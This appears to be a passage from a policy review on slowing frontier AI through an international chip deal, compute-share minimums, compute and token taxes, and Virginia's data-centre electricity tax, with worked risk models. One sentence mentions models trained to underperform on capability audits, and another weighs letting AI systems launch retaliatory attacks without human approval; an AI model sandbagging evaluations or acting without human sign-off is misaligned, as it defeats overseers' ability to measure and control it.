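Other countries would want a say too. Astral Codex Ten explains that middle powers receive a share of compute as a condition of joining. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the AI 2040 scenario treats these countries as a side issue when they have real bargaining power. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union would bargain over access to technology, exemptions and a share of the profits, as would cloud providers and equipment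 manufacturers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario has no real procedure for making decisions. The scenario bans a training practice when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. If countries set chip caps in the same way, a company deciding whether to build a data centre would find it hard to predict how many permits would be on sale in three years.

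### What happens if the agreement fails

Forethought's main objection is that Plan A lets the world accumulate "dry tinder", meaning chips that could fuel an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. Plan A pauses software progress around 2030, before this happens, but the stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then breaks down, the explosion happens on far more hardware.

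The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as many chips would make the explosion about five times faster. Speed therefore grows roughly with the number of chips to the power of 0.7, which makes it possible to compare Plan A with other growth limits:

| Growth in chips before the deal fails | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling each year for three years (8×) | 4× | 85 days |
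| Fourfold each year for three years (64×) | 18× | 20 days |
| Plan A by 2033 (100×) | 25× | 15 days |
| Plan A by 2040 (10,000×) | 625× | 14 hours |

Software adds to the problem because companies must publish their new algorithms even if the Consortium forbids their use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. Forethought also fears that the pause would be unstable, because a government that suspected a rival of preparing a secret explosion would be tempted to start its own first.

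How much risk a faster explosion adds depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the plan. Forethought accepts that it adds little if the slower explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone. The faster explosion adds a lot of risk if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent. But a fast explosion in 2035 could still be safer than a slow one in 2030 if researchers learn enough about controlling AI during the pause.

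The authors knew about the problem, which Forethought's writer had raised in comments on a draft. Their answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, within American reach. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival country, so whichever country broke the deal should lose the hardware it needs.

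Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation could take days, by which time the explosion might be over. A government might also decide not to retaliate, since both countries would lose their data centres. They would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, or the robots could quickly rebuild everything. By then, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because each country keeps some chips in storage in proportion to what it had before the deal, so the American lead would return to ten to one after the destruction. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but also make a false alarm extremely damaging.

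Forethought would rather governments began by banning new chips and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If that proved dangerous, governments could allow more chips later, but once companies had built billions of chips, it would be very hard to make them destroy any. A ban would also make compute much scarcer than Plan A would. Forethought admits that a ban could make AI less safe in some ways, because developers would have to rely more on smaller models whose reasoning is harder to read, and new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. It leans towards the ban but is not sure which approach is safer.

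## Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research

A cap on chips leaves companies free to decide what to run on them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, a month after Plan A, instead proposes rules for how American developers divide their compute. It responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 AI company employees asked the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI development.

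Minimum shares of compute for certain uses are the second of the project's four options, which are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. The first is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, the third is a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research, and the fourth is a ceiling on the existential risk each company may cause, such as 1 percent a month. In the project's example, at least 70 percent of compute goes to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, which covers training stronger models, running experiments and using AI to do either.

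This would be a drastic change. Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement for its share offering, which implies that at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Anthropic's rough estimate for a single week is that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to safety research over four years.

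### What the remaining 5 percent would buy

Five percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 87,000 H100 equivalents. If OpenAI did no other capability research, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 33 days or repeat Grok 4's training run in 166 days. SpaceXAI's 5 percent, about 31,000 H100 equivalents, would need 470 days to repeat the Grok 4 run. The rule limits each company's total capability research, so the company with the most chips could still train the largest model.

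It also makes compute for training worth far more to a developer than the market price. For the earlier developer, each doubling of a run is worth $1 billion, and compute costs $139 million per 10^26 FLOP. If it has 40 × 10^26 FLOP and puts its whole 5 percent into one run of 2 × 10^26, extra training compute is worth 1,443 ÷ 2, or about $722 million per 10^26 FLOP. This shadow price is more than five times what a cloud company would charge.

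To train on another 10^26 FLOP and keep the required shares, the developer would have to buy 20 times that much compute and use 14 parts for customers, 5 for safety research and 1 for training. If revenue from customers only covers the cost of serving them, and the safety research earns nothing, the developer has to cover the other 6 parts itself, which cost 6 × $139 million = $834 million. That is more than the extra training is worth to the developer, so it stops buying. If it could choose its total compute from scratch, it would train with 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a sixth of the 10.4 × 10^26 it would choose without the rule.

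Profitable customers change this result. A profit of $60 million on each 10^26 FLOP of customer compute would pay for both the safety research and the training, and the developer would then expand as far as demand allowed. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion to his paper on allocation, Gan (2026) mentions the same weakness in environmental rules that limit pollution per unit of output, which a firm can sometimes meet by producing more.

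In the break-even case, the rule works like a 500 percent tax on all capability research. The rate is the same for small experiments and the largest run, so a developer could protect its largest run by cancelling experiments.

### How auditors would check the shares

The AI Futures Project wants auditors from the government or independent organisations to work inside each company with the access of a privileged employee. They would check that the compute a company reports as customer use serves customers. The project thinks interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties are harsh enough.

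Some customer use could still help train the next model. A developer could sell access to an outside firm, which would generate synthetic data or have the model attempt practice problems, then grade the results and sell them back to the developer. If a seventh of the customer compute were used this way, the share of total compute serving capability research would rise from 5 to 15 percent. The developer could also train on its own records of customers' conversations. The project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data or anything else they retain from serving customers.

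Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the project would make companies publish the code and results of work done with the compute reserved for safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then mostly need to check that the work was public, rather than decide whether it counted as safety research.

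If researchers have to publish all their code, a company may also keep them from using its best models and methods, and they may then learn little about the systems that matter. The project would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors for more exceptions. It would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to 25 percent once the rules worked. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

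The project also considers a private alternative, in which auditors judge whether the work is safety research and estimate how much it would help the company's own models. This would keep more of the work relevant, but it would require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's post questioned whether auditors could get this access. The main precedent is the employee-level access that METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, has had at Anthropic. That access is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it if an audit threatened to restrict training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter banks. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for independent auditors, but Gan notes that it doesn't set aside any compute for safety research.

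The project says the government could today require companies to slow down, with almost no preparation, though it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress's approval. One reader replied that no existing federal law mentions how companies divide their compute. The closest, the Defense Production Act, exists mainly to make factories produce more. The reader estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years, while the project's researchers expect AI to fully automate software engineering between 2027 and 2030. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

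### Gan's model of the choice

Requiring more safety research raises the question of who should give up the compute for it. Gan models one laboratory from the full automation of software engineering until AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period lasts 18 months at full speed. The laboratory initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

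Each use of compute has diminishing returns. The speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, so halving its share delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. Half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the laboratory learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The value of customer services grows with the square root of their compute and is multiplied by the quality of the model.

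The danger at any moment is

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Slower progress means more months of exposure to h, but it also gives S more time to grow. If the total hazard over the period is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

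A regulator minimises that probability under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. No level of capability may be delayed by more than 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

If the extra safety compute comes only from customers, capability research keeps its 50 percent and nothing arrives late. With the same loss of services, the result depends on when the laboratory does the safety research:

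| Timing of safety research | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no extra safety | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change of share | 25.8%, then 5% from 30% of the way | 52.1% |
| Up to eleven changes | over a third at first, 5% from halfway | 51.0% |

Safety research is better done early because it reduces all later danger. It also takes less away from customers then, since the laboratory has less compute and weaker models. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the last rule lowers it to 14 percent.

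These results follow from a scenario and are not forecasts. The assumed productivity of safety research, like the 75 percent, rests on the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan sets it so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 percent, but nobody has measured the real value. If safety research were half as productive and the underlying danger the same, the risk at full speed would be 94 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent would lower it only to 88 percent.

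### Customers or capability research

At the constant share in the table, shifting one more percentage point of compute to safety reduces the danger 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it also means the laboratory finishes capability research later, and so has to wait longer before it can give that compute to customers.

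How much customers lose from waiting depends on how much compute they can use. Under the constant rule, they have 35.2 percent before the end. If they can use everything that becomes free, their share rises to 95 percent, and the value of their services rises by √(95 ÷ 35.2) − 1, or 64 percent. If they can never use more than 45 percent, the value rises by only 13 percent, so they lose little by waiting.

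The two sources are equally good when finishing raises the value by 34 percent, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5 percent afterwards. Above this threshold, customers should give up the extra compute, while below it capability research should give up some too.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that extra safety compute should come from capability research, even if customers could use all the compute. The threshold of 63.5 percent assumes that the laboratory uses half its compute for capability research. If it uses more, each percentage point moved out of capability research delays the laboratory less. Once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, it should contribute regardless of how much customers could use later. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, up from at least 62 percent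 in 2025. Gan concludes that Anthropic should find extra safety compute by slowing capability work. However, the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so capability research's share could still be below 64 percent.

The threshold also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra compute to customer services diminishes. If the value of these services grows with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, capability research should contribute in every case. It should also contribute if the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30 percent of their services, because each further cut does more harm than the last.

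### The 70 and 25 percent minimums in the same model

Gan's rule takes compute from customers without reducing the compute for capability research. Because the AI Futures Project's minimums give customers and safety research more compute, taken entirely from capability research, the fall from 75 to 51 percent does not estimate their effect.

Gan's equations can still give a rough idea of the effect. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on them directly, which brings the effective share to 10 percent. Progress at the start then runs at √(10 ÷ 50), or 45 percent, of its full speed. Because compute keeps growing, a level of capability that would have arrived in month t arrives instead in month

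12 × log2(1 + (2^(t/12) − 1) ÷ 0.447).

| Progress through the period | Month at full speed | Month under the minimums | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Half | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| Three quarters | 17 | 27 | 10 |
| End | 18 | 28 | 10 |

Nearly all of the delay comes in the first half. The second half takes 3.7 months instead of 2.9, even though it contains three quarters of the danger at full speed. By the end, the slowed laboratory has so much more compute that it progresses at 80 percent of the full-speed rate.

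The AI Futures Project used a different model of AI progress and also found that most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. The project wants the opposite, because moving too fast is more dangerous late in the period, and smarter AI systems could make better use of extra time for safety research. The one advantage it sees in an early delay is that competitors have weaker models to steal or copy while security improves.

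Even an early delay helps a lot in Gan's scenario, because safety knowledge keeps building up. With 25 percent of compute for safety throughout, the same calculation gives about a 19 percent probability of catastrophe. But customers would lose more than ten times what Gan's main limit allows. Although they would have a larger share of compute during the period, better models and the compute that becomes free at the end would reach them up to ten months late.

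The delay is also close to the 12-month limit. If publication worked perfectly and safety research added nothing to capabilities, the end would come 15 months late, and a rival might have overtaken the laboratory by then.

### Growing companies and companies with few customers

Limiting capability research to a fixed share of a company's compute restricts it less as the company grows. If compute doubles every six months, 5 percent of the company's compute in 20 months will equal 50 percent of what it has today. Gan argues in a companion paper that this growth can help safety work, because a laboratory that waits a year can follow its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for safety. But a government that wanted to hold capability research at its reduced level would have to cut the share from 5 percent to 1.25 percent within a year.

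The AI Futures Project replies that the government should measure capabilities regularly and adjust the minimums. Auditors would test internal models, perhaps with an index that combines many benchmarks. Companies could train models to do badly on these tests, though the project expects auditors to catch this by training the models further and by reviewing the companies' research. The adjustments would also need to be precise, because raising the customer minimum from 70 to 71 percent would remove a fifth of the compute for capability research.

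The customer minimum is hardest on companies that have more chips than their customers can use. Suppose a developer has 300,000 chips but only enough demand to keep 60,000 busy. Those 60,000 have to make up at least 70 percent of the chips in use, so the developer can run about 86,000 in total. At most 4,300 could do capability research, instead of the 15,000 it could use with enough customers. The other 214,000 chips would sit idle unless the developer attracted more use by cutting its prices or giving the service away. Google could meet the minimum much more easily, particularly if auditors counted its search users as outside customers.

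The project says that compute limits would apply to all frontier companies equally, which makes it hard for a government to use them against a company it dislikes. But the burden of equal percentages would fall mainly on newcomers. A minimum that rose with a company's revenue would help them, but, like a revenue test for a charge, it would miss well-funded startups with little revenue.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, suggests a milder version. The government would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company whose research crossed that threshold would then get incentives to move compute to customers, new applications or safety research. The institute wants any such policy not to disadvantage more cautious companies, and it leaves open how the compute should be divided and whether the government should influence this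 at all.

Cautious countries could also fall behind. The AI Futures Project replies that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, and that the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. The project would prefer a ceiling on risk to minimum shares if governments could run one well, because a company could then be allowed to move faster if it became safer. Gan explains that a ceiling fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, while fixed shares fix the delay and let the danger vary. But a ceiling depends on assessors' estimates of existential risk, which companies would dispute and a hostile government could abuse. It is easier for an auditor to prove that a company used 10 percent of its compute for capability research when the limit was 5 percent.

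## A tax on all AI computing

A tax on all AI computing, usually called a compute tax, would charge a company for every use of compute but, unlike minimum shares, would not restrict how the company divides it. The idea spread quickly in the United States in 2026. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, promotes it, and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". The economist Brian Albrecht mentions both men in his essay against the tax, Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026).

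Supporters want different things from the tax. Business Report, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article, mentions redistributing wealth, slowing automation and funding social services. Others want to slow AI development itself so that workers and governments have time to adjust, according to *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, a critique by the technology think tank ITIF. One tax can't easily do all of this. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, for the Tax Policy Center, that a tax which sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

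### The proposals in Congress

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish between taxing the stock of compute (chips and data centres) and taxing the flow of output, such as tokens and images. Albrecht reports that they are more sympathetic to taxing the flow. The main American proposals of 2026 also tax sales more than chips.

Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August. According to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. The government would spend the money on creating jobs, and the rate would rise with unemployment. PolicyRisk's unofficial summary gives starting rates of 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on transactions. These are close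 to the 3 percent of model revenue that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested, according to Fortune (2026). If an unsigned article on Puresource News is right, an earlier version of Casar's idea also counted the compute used to train and run models. Unlike the bill, that version would have taxed training directly.

Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill would instead tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators to fund help for workers, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced in October. The draft doesn't specify the rate, but it would be higher for data centres that the largest cloud companies use, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a tax of 10 percent of gross revenue, and Senator Elizabeth Warren prefers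 a tax on data centres' energy use.

None of these proposals charges by the FLOP. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on cloud computing, computer equipment and tokens, but it doesn't list a tax per FLOP either.

Wyden is due to become chairman of the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, after Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress. Mayer Brown thinks a data-centre tax is unlikely to pass by itself but could become part of a larger law, such as one that funds roads. The law firm Akin expects existing tax breaks for data centres to be an easier target than a new excise tax (*Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think*, 2026).

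### What a flat rate does to training runs

A 10 percent tax on all compute adds $1.4 million to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run and $69 million to a run the size of Grok 4's. It also adds $175 million to the annual cost of running 100,000 H100s for customers. Every marginal cost rises by the same 10 percent, so this tax, like the flat tax in the first worked example, doesn't single out large runs or training as a whole.

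The tax would still shrink the largest runs somewhat. Without it, the developer from the earlier examples, for which each doubling of a run is worth $1 billion, chooses a run of 10.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If cloud companies pass on the whole tax, the price of 10^26 FLOP rises from $139 million to $153 million and the developer cuts the run to 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Taxing inference reduces the best size for a training run further, because it lowers the profit from a larger run. Suppose the compute for inference costs half of what customers pay, and the developer can't raise its prices. The tax raises that cost from 50 to 55 percent of revenue, so the profit on each sale falls by a tenth. The best size for the run is then 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 18 percent below the original. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the tax offsets about a month and a half of growth.

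Unlike a tax set as a percentage of the price, a fixed tax per FLOP would add a larger percentage to the costs of customers that pay less for computing. At $13.9 million per 10^26 FLOP, it would add 10 percent for a developer that pays $2 per H100-hour, but less than 2 percent for a customer that pays Google's on-demand rate of $11.06. The largest customers usually get the lowest prices, so the tax would tend to fall more heavily on them in percentage terms. But the percentage depends on the price a developer pays rather than its size, so a small developer with a cheap contract would pay the same high percentage.

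A tax on buying chips affects the choice of a run's size less directly. The New Carlisle site cost about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, so a 10 percent tax on the whole site would add $5,000 per H100 equivalent, or 11 cents per hour over five years of constant use. Once the owner has paid it, starting a larger run adds no further tax. Developers would pay nothing on chips they already own, which would give them an advantage over newcomers.

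### Taxing tokens instead

*Position* proposes a token tax set as a percentage of the bill for using a model. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that charges $1 for tokens pays 10 cents to the government. Developers already count and bill for tokens, so sales are easy to observe. But the number of tokens in a given text depends on the language and the software that splits it up, and less efficient models can generate far more tokens for the same task, according to National Law Review. Taxing the value of tokens rather than their number, as Casar's bill does, avoids some of these problems.

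Like Bornstein and Bedi's cap on inference, a token tax exempts training but reduces what a trained model earns. In the example above, a 10 percent token tax takes 10 of the 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. The value of a larger run falls by a fifth, so the developer chooses a run of 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP. This is slightly smaller than the run under the compute tax, because a tenth of revenue is twice as much as a tenth of the cost of inference.

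The table shows how the result changes if the developer keeps the model for its own work, assuming that inference compute also costs half the value of internal use. Run sizes are in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Source of the model's value | No tax | 10% compute tax | 10% token tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to customers | 10.4 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Half sales, half internal use | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Internal use | 10.4 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

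A token tax therefore misses the case that worries the AI Futures Project most, in which a company uses its best models mainly to build better ones. It would also have little effect at the rates proposed in Congress. A tax of 3 percent on revenue would shrink the run in the top row by 6 percent, and with runs growing fivefold a year, two weeks of growth would make up the difference.

*Position* rates a FLOP tax as a high risk to innovation and a token tax as a low one. The example suggests that much of this difference comes from an exemption for businesses. Following Korinek and Lockwood, the paper would tax only final consumption, so a business that bought AI services for its own operations would pay no tax. If four fifths of the developer's sales were to businesses, a 10 percent token tax would shrink its training run by 4 percent. But the exemption also removes the direct deterrent to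 automation. A company that replaced its customer-service staff with a chatbot would pay no tax on the chatbot's tokens, although the government might use revenue from other sales to help the staff. Albrecht argues that with this exemption a token tax is simply a sales tax on consumer AI services.

Either version has the advantage that the country where the customer lives could collect the tax. A tax on training goes to the country where the chips are, and developers can move new runs elsewhere.

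### The economic case against

Albrecht's main objection comes from a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. It says that, under certain conditions, a government that needs money should tax the goods and services people consume, not the inputs businesses use to produce them. Compute is an input to many activities, such as drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Albrecht reports that Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

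Suppose a bank can check its transactions for fraud with $100 of compute or $105 of staff time. A 10 percent compute tax raises the cost of using compute to $110, so the bank uses staff. Society spends $5 more on the same work, and the government collects nothing from the tax. If the government instead taxes the bank's customers on the final service, the bank still uses compute because it is cheaper.

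Someone who wants to slow automation may reply that the staff kept their jobs, which was the purpose of the tax. Diamond and Mirrlees would let the bank automate and have the government use other taxes to help the staff. Their result shows that the government could do this at lower cost, but not that it would.

The second objection is that chips are capital, and economists have long doubted that governments should tax capital. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd showed in the 1980s that, in their models, the best long-run tax on capital income is zero, because a tax on the return to saving compounds. If savings earn 5 percent a year and a tax takes a fifth of that, the saver earns 4 percent. After 30 years the saver has 25 percent less than without the tax, and after 60 years 44 percent less. The tax therefore discourages saving for the distant future much more than saving for the near future.

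Investors can also put their money elsewhere. Albrecht argues that they would build fewer data centres until after-tax returns recovered, and that workers' wages would fall as a result. The argument is most convincing if AI makes workers more productive. If AI mainly replaces them, fewer data centres might protect their wages for a time, which is what supporters of slower automation hope for.

The critics disagree about what to do instead. Gordon and Patel want heavier taxes on capital income in general, because much of the gain from AI is likely to go to owners of capital, whose income the United States already taxes more lightly than wages. Albrecht thinks any tax on capital is a mistake and prefers a broad tax on consumption, which Gordon and Patel also consider an option. He quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's point that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one with the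 same revenue and 1,000 machines, and suggests removing that difference first.

ITIF worries most about productivity. The Congressional Budget Office expects American labour productivity to grow by only 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with over 3 percent in many years of the 1960s. A compute tax would make AI more expensive to adopt, particularly for small firms. ITIF also doubts that AI will cause the mass unemployment the tax is meant to address, since it estimates that at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation. These arguments count against taxing inference, but they apply much less to a charge on a few very large training runs.

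Lawmakers would also have to define taxable compute, which is hard because the same chip can run a video game or a language model. Albrecht expects any definition to be either so narrow that companies relabel their work or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. Faivre and Cen are more hopeful, because lawmakers can tax something easily measured, such as electricity, without defining AI. But they concede that an electricity meter cannot show how much of the power went to AI.

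### Taxing a harm

Neither theorem rules out a tax on something that harms other people. Both describe how to raise money when prices already reflect the full costs of what people do. When training endangers others, its price doesn't include that harm, and a corrective tax can make the economy more efficient.

Compute could also benefit others, in which case a subsidy might be better than a tax. Albrecht gives two possible reasons. Manufacturers learn to make chips more cheaply as they make more of them, and AI may lead other industries to inventions whose value AI developers don't capture. He isn't confident about either. Nvidia might keep most of the gains from cheaper chipmaking, and he is wary of anyone who justifies a policy by asserting that AI has large unpriced effects, good or bad.

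The right corrective rate is the harm to others minus the benefit to others. A single rate for all compute works badly when different uses have different effects. Suppose that each 10^26 FLOP of inference brings others $5 million in benefits, while each 10^26 FLOP used in the largest runs does $50 million of harm. If inference is nine tenths of all compute, the average harm is

0.9 × (−$5m) + 0.1 × $50m = $0.5m.

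A flat tax set at this average would add 0.4 percent to the price of compute, assuming the largest training runs and inference respond equally to price. The tax should instead be 36 percent on the largest runs, and inference should receive a small subsidy. These figures are invented, but a flat tax will charge large runs too little and inference too much whenever the danger comes mainly from large runs. A tax that rises with the size of the run would fit that danger better.

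Job losses might justify a different tax. Faivre and Cen cite Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that a company which replaces its workers ignores the sales other companies lose when those workers have less to spend. But a compute tax would also fall on training and on AI that helps people do their jobs. A tax on layoffs, which Ramzanali lists, would be more direct, though companies could avoid it by hiring fewer people.

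### Who would pay

A company that pays a computing tax may pass it on to its customers through higher prices. Wyden's white paper, from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), says the largest corporations behind the data-centre boom would bear most of his tax. Whether they would depends on how easily they could raise prices.

A standard formula gives buyers' share of a small tax as the elasticity of supply divided by the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand. (An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 percent.) If supply has an elasticity of 3 and demand has an elasticity of 1, buyers bear three quarters of the tax. With a tax of 20 cents per chip-hour, buyers pay 15 cents more and sellers receive 5 cents less.

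When chips are sold out, as they were in early 2026, supply can hardly change and sellers bear nearly all of the tax. A developer that pays $2.35 per H100-hour would still pay about $2.35 including a 10 percent tax, and the cloud company would keep $2.14, because competition for a fixed number of chips had already pushed the price up to what buyers would pay. The tax would take money from chip owners without shrinking any training run. Over several years, lower profits would lead companies to build fewer data centres, and developers and their customers would bear more of the tax.

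A tax on gross receipts can also be large compared with profits. An operator that keeps 10 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit would lose 30 percent of that profit to a 3 percent receipts tax, and all of it to Gallego's 10 percent tax. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* claims that Wyden's low single-digit rate could push total taxes above 100 percent of profits in some parts of the country. Operators taxed that heavily would eventually have to raise prices or stop building.

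### What the tax might raise

The revenue argument starts from the fact that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, as Ramzanali notes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. If AI replaces workers, revenue could shrink compared with the economy. *Position* gives a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

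(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, the limit falls from 44 to 33 percent of GDP when labour's share of income falls from 57 to 40 percent.

ITIF replies that labour's share would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, whereas it has fallen by an average of about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. But revenue can rise every year and still grow more slowly than the economy, so a slow decline in labour's share could strain public services even if revenue never fell.

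A compute tax would not fill a gap of that size. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. At $2 per hour for each H100 and constant use, that compute is worth $107 billion a year, and a 10 percent tax would raise $10.7 billion if nobody used less. That is about half a percent of the $2 trillion federal deficit for 2026, or $32 for each American. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would require a rate above 300 percent.

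Korinek takes the danger of job losses seriously but says, in a remark Albrecht quotes, that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money". But the tax base is growing fast. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, about twice its share of the $107 billion. Akin reports an estimate that ending one tax break for AI data centres, the immediate deduction of their full cost, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. A 3 percent compute tax on the five developers' 2025 fleets would raise slightly more over the same period.

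Higher tax rates raise more money but also waste more. In the training example, leaving inference aside, a 10 percent tax collects $131 million and costs the developer a further $6 million in forgone value. A 20 percent tax collects $240 million, and the forgone value rises to $23 million, nearly four times as much. A 100 percent tax collects $721 million, and the forgone value is $279 million. Gordon and Patel add that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

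### Paying for oversight and safety research

Much smaller sums could help AI oversight. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the industry could give regulators a steady income at a time when many oversight programmes lack money and governments struggle to compete with companies for experts. On the 2025 figures, a 1 percent compute tax would raise about $1.1 billion a year and barely change the size of any run.

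The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers may drop safety work when compute costs more, and the funded research could partly replace it. The same $1.1 billion would buy outside researchers 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1.5 times the compute used to train Grok 4, though they would also need access to the developers' models.

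The tax could fund a regulator and safety research even if it didn't slow anything down. A regulator that relied on the tax for its budget might even come to dislike measures that reduced training, since they would also reduce its income. Congress could avoid this by setting the budget separately and using the tax to cover it in most years. It could also fund safety research from general taxation, which would be the better choice under Diamond and Mirrlees's result if compute did no harm. Charging the industry makes more sense if developers create the risks that the research is meant to reduce.

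## Electricity taxes and tariffs on data centres

While Congress debates how to tax compute, Virginia has begun to tax the electricity that data centres use. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) describes the tax as the first of its kind and Virginia as the largest data-centre market in the Western Hemisphere.

### Virginia's tax

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges $0.011 for every kilowatt-hour a data centre consumes between July 2026 and July 2028. It applies to facilities that mainly store or process data and have equipment for at least 1 megawatt of power and cooling. Whoever pays the site's electricity bill owes the tax, which the utility adds as a separate line. Operators that generate their own power, for example with gas turbines or solar panels on site, pay the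 same rate directly to the state.

The law exempts facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services. National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* takes this as a sign that AI was the main target. But the definition doesn't distinguish AI from other computing, so a data centre that stores bank records pays the same rate as one that trains models.

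Virginia's electricity tax on data centres came out of a dispute over a sales tax exemption. The state exempts data centres from its 5.3 percent sales tax on servers, software and related equipment, generally if the operator invests at least $150 million and creates 50 well-paid jobs. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* cites a state estimate that this saved the industry $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025. The state Senate wanted to end the exemption in 2027, eight years early. *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that the House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger objected that this would amount to breaking a contract. The legislature adjourned in March without a budget. The Senate later proposed a fee tied to emissions, which would have raised about $1.7 billion over two years. In June the two sides agreed to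 keep the exemption and add the electricity tax, which they expected to raise $600 million a year.

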